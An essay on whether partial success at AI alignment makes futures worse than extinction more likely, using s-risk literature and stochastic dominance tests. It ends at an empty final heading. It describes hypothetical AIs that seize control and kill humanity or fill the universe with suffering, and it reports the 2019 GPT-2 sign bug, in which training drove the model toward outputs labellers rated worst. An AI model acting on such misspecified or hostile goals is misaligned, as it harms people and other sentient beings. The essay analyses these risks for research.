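# Can partial success at AI alignment make outcomes worse than extinction more likely?

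## What partial success is and what counts as worse than extinction

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence whose aims match human values. Researchers in the field worry most about future systems more capable than people. If such a system had aims unrelated to anything people care about, it could take control of the world and kill everyone while pursuing them. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Alignment researchers try to make this kind of extinction less likely.

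Suppose an AI is on course to fill the universe with paperclips. Its developers try to give it human values and mostly succeed, so it now aims to create as many happy beings as it can. But their description of a happy life contains a mistake, and beings who live by it are miserable. The AI is a maximiser, so it tries to fill as much of the universe as possible with these beings. Gloor (2016) calls this case "miserable creatures" in *Suffering-focused AI safety*. If the developers had done nothing, humanity would have died and left paperclips behind, which would have been a better outcome.

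Nobody knows how likely such a case is, but it matters because lowering the chance of extinction must make something else more likely. Some of that probability goes to good futures and some to mediocre ones, and some may go to futures like this one. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), complained that discussions of the long-term future often centre on just two outcomes, extinction and utopia. If those were the only possible outcomes, partial success couldn't do harm.

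### Partial alignment and near misses

Partial alignment means that an AI's aims match human values enough to change the outcome but not enough to guarantee a good one. This excludes an AI that behaves well 95 percent of the time while it is weak but would still kill everyone once it is strong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this possibility in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that alignment need not be perfect, since a competent designer could in principle leave some tolerance for error, but they deny that a "mostly aligned" AI would therefore give a mostly acceptable future. Where they are right, developers have improved the AI's behavior while it is weak without changing the chance of extinction. For an outcome like Gloor's, the AI's aims have to be close enough to human ones that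 it keeps minds in existence or creates new ones.

A near miss is an attempt at alignment that almost succeeds but, because of the remaining error, does more harm than a complete failure would. (In accident reporting, the phrase means an incident that could have hurt someone but didn't.) Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, describes a general version that doesn't involve AI. One agent tries to convey a goal to another, the goal changes slightly on the way, and the result is worse than if the first agent had never tried. One of his examples is the Buddhist custom of freeing doomed animals. In some places, hunters trap birds, sell them to people who want to release them, and wait to catch them again. If the buyers didn't care about animals, nobody would trap those birds. The example shows that near misses happen but not how often, and Tomasik presumes that human concern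 for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes.

Partial success can also be an AI that does exactly what its makers intend, but whose makers have bad intentions. Gloor calls this "controlled AI gone bad" and distinguishes it from near misses because nothing went wrong technically. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* describes a milder version, in which developers align AI with society's present values and lock in society's indifference to some kinds of suffering.

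### How the idea developed

People have suspected that an almost-friendly AI could be worse than an indifferent one since at least 2012, when *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* was circulating on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. "FAI" stood for Friendly AI, roughly what people now call aligned AI. The writer, a software developer, compared the designs surrounding a friendly AI to a minefield. However, the draft's leading example is a fairly gentle extinction rather than something worse. In it, an AI that loves mankind puts it down like an old, sick dog, using a virus that makes its victims blissful until they die.

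A commenter sharpened the argument by saying that as AI designs approach friendliness, they could become much worse than random AIs that just kill everyone. Human error, the commenter argued, makes it all but certain that developers will build either a near miss or one that kills everyone, so it isn't obvious that pushing towards friendliness helps. Another commenter replied that people are too unreliable to get that close to friendliness, and are far more likely to build an AI that just kills everyone. How likely developers are to get that close is still a large part of the dispute.

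The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of alignment research, was considering this question by October 2013. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is the transcript of a meeting at which Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI explained why the institute had turned to technical work. One reason was that he wanted to know how "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" are distributed around friendly ones, and how much extra effort it would take to get past them. He expected to find out by trying to build the systems, and thought philosophy alone wouldn't settle it.

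Tomasik refers readers to an explanation of near misses that David Althaus wrote in 2014. In July of that year, Nick Bostrom (2014) briefly mentioned a "hyper existential catastrophe like some hell scenario" in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*. He was listing exceptions to Maxipok, his rule of thumb that people should maximise the probability of an OK outcome. The rule treats all other outcomes as equally bad, but Bostrom said that someone who thought the risk of a hell scenario was large might accept slightly more existential risk to reduce it. In 2017 Yudkowsky turned the worry into an engineering principle called "separation from hyperexistential risk", which is to keep an AI's design far from any design whose outcome would be worse than quick extinction. Tomasik considers this principle a promising subject for research.

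### Four classes of outcome

Comparing doing alignment work with not doing it requires a scale that includes outcomes worse than extinction. Four classes of outcomes are enough for most purposes.

| Class | What happens | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worse than extinction | The future contains more that is bad than good, for example because suffering fills it | −k |
| Extinction | AI ends humanity quickly and leaves a future of no value | 0 |
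| Flawed survival | Humanity or its successors survive, but the future has only a small part of the value it could have had | d, between 0 and 1 |
| Good future | The future has most of the value it could have had | 1 |

The values 0 and 1 are conventions, like 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water in Celsius, but choosing k and d requires judgement. Setting k at 2 means that one future in the lowest class cancels out two good futures. Setting d at 0.2 means that five flawed futures are worth one good one. Each number is an average over a very mixed class. The lowest class is the most mixed, ranging from a world slightly worse than nothing to torture on a cosmic scale.

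An outcome in the lowest class is also called a hyperexistential catastrophe. The term s-risk, short for suffering risk, overlaps with it. Althaus and Gloor define s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where significance is relative to the suffering expected in the future anyway. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, instead requires the suffering to vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far. Neither definition weighs suffering against happiness. Althaus and Gloor would count an event that adds 10^25 unhappy beings to a future with 10^35 happy ones as an s-risk, though only about one being in ten billion is unhappy and most people would rate that future as a whole near the top of the scale. An s-risk falls in the lowest class only when the suffering outweighs everything else.

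S-risks also differ in where the suffering comes from. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni divides them into incidental s-risks, which are unintended results of pursuing some large goal; agential ones, in which a powerful agent harms others on purpose; and natural ones, which can occur without an agent. Gloor's miserable creatures are an incidental case, and a sadist with an obedient AI would be an agential one.

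The table treats extinction as an outcome with no further suffering, but a real AI takeover might create more. Gloor lists several ways in which an AI with no interest in sentient beings could still cause suffering as a by-product. It might run enormous numbers of worker programs that can suffer, simulate Darwinian evolution in such detail that the simulated animals feel pain, or fight wars with other AIs that it meets in space. The risk depends partly on the AI's goal. A paperclip maximiser has a use for all matter, so it would have little to spare for these other activities, whereas an AI whose only goal is to guard a single paperclip could devote nearly everything to them.

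All of this is speculative, and Gloor admits that it is unclear whether worker programs would do their jobs best if they suffered. Althaus and Gloor reply that only one of the many routes to suffering has to occur, and that evolution, which is as indifferent as a paperclip maximiser, produced a great deal of animal misery. They concede that an indifferent AI could also create happy minds by accident, but they think accidental suffering is more likely because people would find more arrangements of matter terrible than highly valuable. This argument concerns the probability of bad by-products and does little to settle how large k should be.

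A takeover that leaves enough suffering behind is worse than extinction, even if all humans are dead. Such outcomes therefore have some probability without any alignment work, and work that prevents takeovers removes part of it. An estimate of the harm from near misses that alignment work adds has to subtract the harm from the takeovers it prevents. Tomasik is unsure whether the net effect is good or bad. A near-miss AI may have learned enough of human values to avoid the worst suffering, such as torture, while nothing in a paperclip maximiser's goals would stop it from simulating such suffering if that were useful. But he thinks a small subset of near misses could be so bad that they outweigh this benefit even if they are very unlikely.

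### How values fix the zero point and the size of k

Many people believe that an individual can suffer a fate worse than death. Sotala and Gloor extend this idea to civilisations, suggesting that survival may be worse than extinction if most people suffer enormously for most of their lives. Few people would dispute the extreme cases, but ethical views differ on which outcomes are worse than extinction and how much worse they can be.

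A classical utilitarian adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, giving equal weight to equal intensities. An empty universe scores zero, and every future with more suffering than happiness falls in the lowest class. k then depends on how much of the universe goes into suffering. Suppose a good future turns all available resources into happiness. If an AI turned the same resources into suffering just as efficiently, k would be about 1. If suffering were a by-product that used a thousandth of the resources, and there was no happiness, k would be about 0.001. On this view, k gets large only if suffering takes fewer resources to produce than happiness of the same intensity, or if the "good" future falls well short of what was possible.

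Suffering-focused views give suffering more weight. Althaus and Gloor express the difference as a normative exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. If a future has five units of happiness for every unit of suffering, its value is plus 4 at the classical rate of one to one and minus 5 at a rate of ten to one. A classical utilitarian counts that future as survival, while someone using the higher rate counts it as worse than extinction, even though they agree on all the facts about it. The higher rate also raises k for futures that both consider bad. For the mirror-image future above, k rises from about 1 to about 10. The higher rate also lowers the value of good futures that contain some suffering, which makes k larger still when measured against them.

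The most extreme view is strict negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering. On this view, no future is better than an empty universe. The four-class scale then doesn't work, because no future can have the value 1.

A third kind of view limits how good or bad a future can be. Bostrom says that an ordinary person probably doesn't value living for a billion years a million times more than living for a hundred, or raising a thousand children a thousand times more than raising one. If the value of whole futures levels off in the same way, there is a limit to how bad a future can be, and k can't exceed that limit. A tiny chance of cosmic torture then can't outweigh everything else merely because the cosmos is big. The limits on good and bad need not be equal, though. Someone could hold that the worst future is ten times as bad as the best is good.

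Limits on how good or bad an outcome can be also change the value of outcomes between the extremes. If value levels off early, a brutal tyranny confined to one planet may be almost as bad as an outcome can get, and a decent civilisation that never leaves Earth may be close to the best possible. A classical utilitarian would give both a value near zero relative to what a whole universe could hold.

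Concern about the lowest class isn't limited to people with suffering-focused values. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* argues that consequentialist, deontological and virtue-ethical outlooks can all give priority, for different reasons, to preventing vast disasters with many very badly off victims. They needn't agree on a value for k to do so.

### Three claims that people run together

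"Partial alignment is dangerous" can mean three things, none of which implies another: that partial alignment makes outcomes more variable, that it makes the worst outcomes more likely, or that it does more harm than good.

To start with variability, suppose that extinction is certain without some piece of alignment work, so that 100 equally likely futures all have the value 0. The work turns 10 of them into good futures with the value 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. This raises the variance, a standard measure of spread, from 0 to 0.09, but nobody has a reason to object to the work.

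Now suppose the work turns 9 of the 100 futures into good ones and 1 into a future worse than extinction. The chance of the worst class rises from 0 to 1 percent. That chance can rise even when variance falls. Suppose half the futures were initially good and half were extinction, and the work moved 40 futures out of extinction, 39 to good and 1 to the worst class. With k at 1, this would cut the variance roughly in half while still raising the chance of the worst class by 1 percentage point.

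Whether the work does harm on balance depends on k as well as on the probabilities. In the case with 9 good futures and 1 terrible one, the average value changes by (9 − k)/100, which is positive when k is below 9 and negative when it is above 9. A classical utilitarian who puts k near 1 should welcome the work. Someone who accepts the same probabilities but weighs suffering ten to one, and so puts k near 10, should want it stopped or changed.

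## Testing whether an intervention dominates doing nothing

Disagreement about k doesn't always matter. If some alignment work only moved futures from extinction to survival, everyone who ranks the four classes in the same order should want it, whether they put k at 1 or at 1,000. Economists test for cases like this with stochastic dominance, which compares the whole range of outcomes under two options instead of just their averages. Here the options are doing nothing and carrying out an intervention, meaning any work that lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe.

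### The running example

Suppose that without the intervention there is a 0.1 percent chance of an outcome worse than extinction, a 40 percent chance of extinction, a 30 percent chance of flawed survival and a 29.9 percent chance of a good future. The intervention lowers the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points. The destination shares, which are the fractions of those 10 points that go to each of the other outcomes, are 1 percent for outcomes worse than extinction (a), 39 percent for flawed survival (b) and 60 percent for good futures (c). The chances of these outcomes therefore rise by 0.1, 3.9 and 6 points. These numbers are illustrative, as are k = 10 and d = 0.2.

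| Class | Value | Before | After | This class or worse, before | This class or worse, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worse than extinction | −10 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Extinction | 0 | 40% | 30% | 40.1% | 30.2% |
| Flawed survival | 0.2 | 30% | 33.9% | 70.1% | 64.1% |
| Good future | 1 | 29.9% | 35.9% | 100% | 100% |

Without the intervention, the average value of the future is 0.001 × (−10) + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.299 × 1 = 0.349. With it, the average is 0.407, about a sixth higher. The intervention is the better choice for anyone who accepts these numbers and wants the highest average, but it also doubles the chance of the worst class of outcomes.

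### First-order dominance

The last two columns of the table are cumulative distributions, which give the probability of an outcome at each level or worse. One option first-order stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach at least one. This means its cumulative probability is never higher than the other option's and is lower for at least one level.

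The intervention meets this condition at the levels of extinction and flawed survival, where the cumulative probability falls from 40.1 to 30.2 percent and from 70.1 to 64.1 percent, respectively. But at the bottom of the scale it rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, so neither the intervention nor doing nothing dominates the other. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) points out that first-order dominance can't rank two options whose cumulative distributions cross.

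The definition compares total probabilities, regardless of what happens in each particular case. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2020) gives an example with two tickets for a coin toss, one that pays $1 on heads and one that pays $2 on tails. The tails ticket is worse if the coin lands heads, but it still dominates because it gives the same 50 percent chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2. Similarly, an intervention can ruin some futures that would have gone well and still dominate, provided that gains in other futures make up for the losses at every level of value.

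First-order dominance requires only a ranking of outcomes, so the test doesn't use k or d. A classical utilitarian and someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness will get the same answer if they rank the possible futures in the same order. They may get different answers if their rankings differ, as they do for the future with five units of happiness for every unit of suffering, which the classical utilitarian ranks above extinction and the other person ranks below it.

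The main attraction of the test is that a very large group of people will accept its verdict. Utility is a number for how strongly a person wants an outcome, and an expected-utility maximiser chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Think of the four classes as rungs on a ladder. Every option reaches the bottom rung for certain. Its expected utility is therefore the utility of the bottom rung plus, for each step up, the height of the step times the probability of getting at least that far. (Anderson and Leo (2021), in *Sufficient Conditions for jth Order Stochastic Dominance for Discrete Cardinal Variables*, derive the same sum counting down from the top.)

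In the running example, the intervention changes the three probabilities as follows:

- Extinction or better: down 0.1 points, from 99.9 to 99.8 percent
- Flawed survival or better: up 9.9 points, from 59.9 to 69.8 percent
- Good future: up 6 points, from 29.9 to 35.9 percent

With k = 10 and d = 0.2, the steps have heights of 10, 0.2 and 0.8. The change in the average is −0.001 × 10 + 0.099 × 0.2 + 0.06 × 0.8, or about 0.058, which matches the rise from 0.349 to 0.407. If all three changes had been positive, the total would have been positive whatever the heights. Because one is negative, a person could consistently hold that the bottom step is high enough to outweigh the other two. This illustrates the basic theorem about first-order dominance, which is that one option dominates another exactly when every expected-utility maximiser who prefers more value to less finds the first at least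 as good as the second.

The case for an intervention that passed this test would be very strong. Tarsney describes the rule against choosing a dominated option as almost entirely uncontroversial, and the best-known rivals to expected utility theory satisfy it too. He argues informally that nobody could give a good reason for choosing the dominated option, because however good its outcome might be, the other option is at least as likely to turn out at least that good.

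### Second-order dominance

First-order dominance holds when every expected-utility maximiser who prefers more value to less finds one option at least as good as the other. Second-order dominance requires this agreement only among those who are not risk-seeking, meaning that they never prefer a gamble to the certainty of getting its average. For them, each extra unit of value adds no more utility than the unit before.

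According to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, forms of stochastic dominance go back to 1932, but economists developed the idea extensively only from 1969 and 1970. Hadar and Russell (1969) and Hanoch and Levy (1969) independently found the condition under which all risk-averse people agree on which of two distributions is better. HET Website's online introduction, *Riskiness*, gives short proofs for first- and second-order dominance.

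For one option to second-order dominate another, the area under its cumulative distribution, measured from the bottom of the scale up to any level of value, must never be larger than the other's. An advantage low on the scale can therefore make up for a disadvantage higher up, but not the reverse.

For example, suppose a heavy-handed safety policy also shifts 10 percentage points of probability from extinction to flawed survival, but its restrictions shift another point from good futures to flawed ones. The four probabilities are now 0.1, 30, 41 and 28.9 percent. First-order dominance fails because a good future has become less likely. Up to the value 0, the areas with and without the policy are equal, at 0.01. Up to 0.2 they are 0.070 with the policy and 0.090 without it, and up to 1 they are 0.639 and 0.651. The policy therefore second-order dominates doing nothing, and only someone risk-seeking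 could reasonably reject it. Unlike the first-order result, this one depends on d. If flawed survival were worth less than one eleventh of a good future, the policy would lower the average value and the test would fail.

The running example fails in the opposite place. Between −10 and 0, the cumulative probability includes only the worst class, so the area up to 0 is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 without the intervention and 0.02 with it. Higher up, the area is smaller with the intervention (0.080 versus 0.090 at 0.2, and 0.593 versus 0.651 at 1). But the condition has to hold at every level, and it fails from just above −10 to about 0.1. Someone who cares only about avoiding outcomes worse than extinction counts as risk-averse in the technical sense and would choose to do nothing.

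Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, explained what such a person dislikes. They compared options with the same average and considered three definitions of the riskier one: it equals the other plus random noise that averages zero, every risk-averse person likes it less, or it can be constructed from the other by moving probability from the middle of the distribution to the tails. They proved that the three definitions are equivalent. Shifting probability outward to better and worse outcomes without changing the average is called a mean-preserving spread.

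Their proof contained an error in how it constructs the spreads, which Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) found and corrected in *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, showing that the conclusions stand. For two simple lotteries with the same average, Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, later gave a more direct proof that a series of such spreads turns the dominant lottery into the dominated one.

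The running example contains a mean-preserving spread. Of the 10 points that leave extinction, 0.1 go to the worst class, which has a value of −10, and 1 of the 6 points that go to good futures exactly cancels this loss. Together, these 1.1 points add risk without changing the average. The other 8.9 points are pure improvement, with 3.9 going to flawed survival and 5 to good futures. Risk-averse people all like the improvement and dislike the spread, but they may disagree about which matters more.

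### Why higher orders fail too

Economists have also defined third-order dominance, fourth-order dominance and so on. Each order narrows the group of people who have to agree, so it can rank more pairs of options. But at every order, an intervention that makes the worst possible outcome even slightly more likely fails to dominate doing nothing.

*Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (Guan, Zou and Hu, 2026) gives a formula for testing stochastic dominance of any order n. We choose a level of value x and find how far each of an option's outcomes falls short of it. We then raise the shortfalls to the power n − 1, average them using the probabilities, and divide by (n − 1)!. Outcomes above x count as zero in the average. An intervention dominates doing nothing only if its result is no higher than that of doing nothing for every x.

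Now choose any x between −10 and 0. Only the worst class falls short of it, so the formula gives

p × (x + 10)ⁿ⁻¹ / (n − 1)!

where p is the probability of the worst class. The intervention doubles p, so it doubles the result for every n. The same thing happens if p rises by one part in a billion, although the result then rises by less. Any net rise in the probability of the very worst outcome is therefore enough to break dominance at all orders. Anderson and Leo's version for a short list of outcomes leads to the same conclusion, because at every order the entry for the worst outcome is just that outcome's own probability.

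The intervention compares worse with doing nothing at higher orders, because they raise large shortfalls to higher powers. At second order, it did worse only at levels up to about 0.1, but at third order it does worse at every level from just above −10 to 1. Doing nothing still doesn't dominate the intervention at any order. Guan and colleagues note that an option can dominate only if its average is at least as high as the other's, and doing nothing has the lower average.

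### Why variance is the wrong test

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a poor measure of the danger from partial alignment, even though partial alignment can make outcomes more variable. A small change to the running example shows why. Suppose the 0.1 points of averted probability that went to the worst class go to flawed survival instead. The probabilities after the intervention are then 0.1, 30, 34 and 35.9 percent.

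This version dominates doing nothing at first order, and so at every order, because it leaves the chance of the worst class unchanged and raises both the chance of flawed survival or better and the chance of a good future. Yet the variance rises from about 0.289 to 0.299, because extinction, at 0, is closer to the original mean of 0.349 than good futures are, at 1. Someone who ranked options by the mean minus eight times the variance would therefore reject this intervention, even though it dominates doing nothing.

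Economists have argued about this for decades, because investors commonly compare assets by mean and variance. *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) recounts how the insurance theorist Borch offered a proof that no rational investor's preferences could depend on those two numbers alone. The paper mainly covers the early literature that followed, including the arguments for setting Borch's reasoning aside. The defence of variance works best in special cases, and Rothschild and Stiglitz accept it for distributions that differ only in where they are centred and how far they are stretched. A small chance of a terrible future changes the shape of the distribution, so it falls outside that exception.

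A risk-averse person may prefer the option with the higher variance, even when two options have the same mean. Suppose one option gives −1 or 1 with equal probability, and another gives −3 or 3 with a probability of 5 percent each, and 0 otherwise. Both average 0, and their variances are 1 and 0.9. A risk-averse person who minds only outcomes below −1 prefers the first option, because it never gives less than −1. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that examples like this exist for every risk-averse person whose utility function isn't quadratic. Comparing a few more summary statistics, such as a measure of lopsidedness, wouldn't establish dominance either, because, as Arnold and colleagues note, no finite number of such comparisons is enough.

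### When the worst outcomes become likelier

An intervention on AI should be judged by whether it lowers the total chance of an outcome worse than extinction, counting both the cases it causes and the cases it prevents. Some of the takeovers it averts would have been worse than extinction too. People judge seat belts the same way. A seat belt occasionally traps someone in a burning car, but people wear them because they prevent many more deaths than they cause.

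Let u be the chance that an uncontrolled AI leads to an outcome worse than extinction. Let v be the chance that the survival which replaces it does. If the intervention averts takeovers with a total probability of q, then

change in the probability of the worst class = q × (v − u)

The worst class becomes more likely only if v exceeds u. Neither a large v nor a vivid story about how alignment could go wrong is enough to show this.

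The share a in the running example is a net figure that includes both effects. Suppose that the initial 0.1 percent chance of the worst class comes entirely from takeovers. The total probability of takeover is then 40.1 percent, and u is 0.1/40.1, or about a quarter of 1 percent. An intervention that averts a quarter of all takeovers removes 10 points of extinction and 0.025 points of the worst class. For the chance of the worst class to rise to 0.2 percent, the survival that replaces these takeovers must add 0.125 points, which requires a v of about 1.25 percent. So v must be about five times u in this example. If v were 0.1 percent instead, the chance of the worst class would fall to about 0.085 percent, and the intervention would dominate on the four-class scale.

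But a single comparison of u and v treats all outcomes worse than extinction as equally bad. Dominance requires that, for every level of badness, the futures that replace averted takeovers be no more likely than the takeovers were to be at least that bad.

Suppose that 25 out of every 10,000 averted takeovers would have ended worse than extinction, each with a value of −5. Of the 10,000 futures that replace them, only 10 are worse than extinction, but one has a value of −1,000 and the other nine −5. Here v is well below u, so futures worse than extinction become less likely overall. The intervention still doesn't dominate doing nothing, because it creates a chance of −1,000 where there was none. The average value of the futures worse than extinction also drops from −5 to −104.5, so a calculation that kept k fixed would miss most of the harm. Tomasik's worry about a small subset of near misses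 has this pattern.

At the levels above extinction, the inequality holds automatically if the averted takeovers would all have ended in extinction or worse, because replacing them cannot make flawed survival or good futures less likely. If an intervention also changes futures in which humanity would have survived anyway, as the heavy-handed safety policy does, the comparison must include its effect on those futures too.

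Statisticians can test dominance on data when events repeat. Arnold and colleagues developed a method for doing this while the data are still coming in, and used it to test whether baseball pitchers do worse the third time they face the same batters. There are no records of AI takeovers and near misses to compare, so estimates of u and v have to rest mostly on arguments about how AI systems and the people who control them might behave.

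### Absolute and conditional probabilities

Whether an intervention dominates doing nothing depends on the absolute probability of each outcome, which is its chance out of all possible futures. A conditional probability, such as the chance of a terrible future given that humanity avoids extinction, can move in the opposite direction from the absolute probability of the same outcome.

At the start of the running example, 60 percent of futures avoid extinction and 0.1 percent are in the worst class, so the chance of the worst class if extinction is avoided is 0.1/60, or 0.167 percent. Suppose a different intervention raises the first figure to 70 percent and the second to 0.11 percent. The conditional chance falls to 0.157 percent, so futures without extinction have become safer. But because there are more of them, the absolute chance of the worst class still rises, and the intervention does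 not dominate doing nothing.

The opposite mistake is to look only at the futures that turn out no better than extinction. In the version of the running example that passes the test, the intervention reduces the probability of extinction or worse from 40.1 to 30.1 percent. The worst class has a probability of 0.1 percent both before and after, but its share of these bad futures grows from 0.25 to 0.33 percent because extinction is less likely. A future that is no better than extinction is therefore more likely to be worse than extinction. This is no objection to the intervention, because the overall probability of a future worse than extinction has not increased.

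The same care applies to v, which is a conditional probability. If v is 1 percent and u is zero, an intervention that lowers the probability of takeover by 10 percentage points raises the probability of the worst class by 0.1 points. One that lowers the probability of takeover by 0.01 points raises it by only 0.0001 points. Both fail the dominance test, which doesn't measure the size of the increase.

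### What failing the test leaves open

An intervention on AI that fails the test may still be well worth carrying out, because most worthwhile activities slightly raise the risk of the worst possible outcome. For example, a person who drives to a friend's wedding instead of staying at home is slightly more likely to be killed on the road. If death is the worst outcome on that person's scale, going to the wedding does not dominate staying at home at any order, but hardly anyone would call going a mistake.

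If the intervention fails the test, people can disagree about it without being inconsistent. Tarsney notes that, for a fixed ranking of outcomes, a person can prefer one option to another and still satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory exactly when the other option doesn't dominate it. In the running example neither option dominates, so either preference is coherent. However, the test has to accommodate some very unusual preferences. *Preferred by all and preferred by most decision makers* criticizes the standard rules for this and proposes "almost stochastic dominance", which sets extreme preferences aside. Tarsney argues that some options that fail the test can pass it if there is enough uncertainty about how much value the rest of the world contains.

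People who rank the classes in the same order disagree only because they weigh the 0.1 points lost at the bottom step differently against the 9.9 and 6 points gained above it. The average rises by 0.058 when k is 10, but falls by 0.032 when k is 100 and everything else stays the same.

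## Estimating the chance of a near miss in an AI's values

In the running example, the chance of extinction falls by 10 percentage points, and 0.1 of those points go to outcomes worse than extinction. Near misses are one way this could happen. No powerful AI has produced one yet, so nobody can estimate how common they are from past cases. The available evidence consists of two thought experiments, a bug from 2019, a set of theorems, and a growing number of experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots.

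### A flipped sign and badly built minds

Tomasik's essay on the website Reducing Suffering describes two scenarios. In the first, SignFlip, an AI is told to maximise a function V, which perfectly describes human values by assigning a number to every possible future. Then a cosmic ray hits the computer and flips a sign, so the AI maximises −V and aims for the future people would rate lowest. The more carefully its makers described their values, the worse this future is. For example, if they had persuaded everyone to care about insects, the AI would have a reason to torment insects too.

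The other scenario, MisconfiguredMinds, is close to Gloor's case of the miserable creatures. The AI builds minds slightly wrong, and they live with something like severe depression or schizophrenia. Tomasik finds this a little more realistic than SignFlip. He also expects it to contain far less suffering for its size, because the suffering is only a side effect. SignFlip would therefore have a much larger k.

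Tomasik hopes that SignFlip is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory protects against cosmic rays, and separate teams could write down the objective independently to catch human errors. But people do make this kind of mistake. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. A staff member meant to type "illegitimate" but replied that it was "a legitimate email", and the hackers got into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

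Tomasik also describes how the risk of a near miss might depend on the amount of alignment research. He assumes that with no research, the AI is something like a paperclip maximiser and has no connection to human values, so the risk is about zero. With perfect research, the AI is fully aligned and the risk is zero again. The risk must therefore peak somewhere in between, which he compares to the Laffer curve, where tax revenue first rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up. More research raises the risk if the world has not yet reached the peak and lowers it if the world has passed it.

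This reasoning shows that there is a peak, but not where it is or how high. It could be a low hump or a narrow spike just short of perfect alignment. The left end of the curve is also less certain than it looks, because today's language models learn human concepts, including cruel ones, from human writing before any alignment work.

The curve also leaves out all other sources of suffering. Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse overall than wide misses such as paperclip maximisers, partly because a near-miss AI might have learned to avoid the worst kinds of agony. He adds that many near-miss AIs might misunderstand what sentience is. They could then create far fewer sentient beings than an aligned AI would, and so perhaps less suffering.

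### Testing the one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik uses a rough calculation to show why SignFlip could matter even if it is very unlikely. Suppose that the future will by default contain a millionth (10⁻⁶) of the maximum possible suffering. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most this millionth, while SignFlip would create the maximum. If the chance of SignFlip is greater than one in a million, on these numbers it would be better if nobody had values opposed to suffering.

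To check this, let s be the default amount of suffering as a fraction of the maximum, and let p be the chance that making the AI oppose suffering leads to SignFlip. In the best case, the AI removes all suffering unless its sign flips, in which case it produces the maximum. The expected amount of suffering is then p, compared with s if the AI has no concern for suffering, so the concern does harm when p is greater than s. If the AI would remove only half of the default suffering, the threshold falls to about s/2, so a threshold of one in a million already favors the case for making AI care about suffering.

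However, s is an average over all possible futures, so it must include every other route to enormous suffering. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a sadistic ruler will create as much suffering as possible, then s is at least 10⁻⁴ and the threshold is at least a hundred times higher. And p should include only the *extra* risk. Tomasik notes that classical and negative utilitarianism have the same worst possible outcome. So if an AI was going to be a classical utilitarian anyway, making it a negative utilitarian instead would not increase the damage from a sign flip.

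The calculation depends most on counting only suffering. In the running example, the additional flawed and good futures are worth 0.039 × 0.2 + 0.06 × 1, or 0.0678. To cancel this gain, the probability of SignFlip would have to rise by 6.8 percentage points if its value is −1, or by about 0.7 points if its value is −10. An increase of one in a million would cancel the gain only if SignFlip were about 68,000 times as bad as a good future is good. Some people with suffering-focused values would accept a ratio like that, but a classical utilitarian who puts k near 1 would not.

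Tomasik himself calls the calculation simplistic. He suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good, at least among people who can research such questions, but he is less sure about trying to write that concern into an AI.

### The GPT-2 sign error

A team at OpenAI accidentally flipped a sign while training GPT-2, an early language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes how the team trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a particular style, such as with positive sentiment. The model wrote four continuations of each passage, and paid labellers picked the best. The team used these choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict what the labellers would like. Then they adjusted GPT-2 so that its continuations got higher scores from the reward model.

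On its own, this method tends to produce nonsense that happens to score well. The team therefore subtracted a penalty when GPT-2 drifted away from its original way of writing:

total reward = predicted rating − β × drift

The drift is the logarithm of how much likelier a text has become under the adjusted model than under the original one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (Averaged over the model's output, the drift is a standard quantity called the KL divergence.)

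While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text. If the whole total changes sign, the model gains by drifting as far as it can from normal language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The two minus signs in front of the drift would then cancel, so that the model was maximising

−predicted rating − β × drift

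Training therefore rewarded text that people would hate but that still read like normal English. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep while this happened and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord that lets any worker in a Toyota factory stop the production line.

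OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The output was maximally bad only by the labellers' standards, for continuations about 20 words long, and the damage was a wasted training run. Still, the system competently optimised against human preferences.

Two details make the case more worrying than a simple slip. First, one bug caused both of the sign changes that the outcome required, so multiplying their small probabilities as if they were independent would have made the outcome seem much less likely than it was. Second, the reward model was crude. The team needed only about 5,000 human comparisons to get good results on the style tasks. An AI doesn't need a perfect description of human values to find something that people strongly dislike, although it would need a far better one to find the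 worst possible future.

### The dispute over what the bug shows

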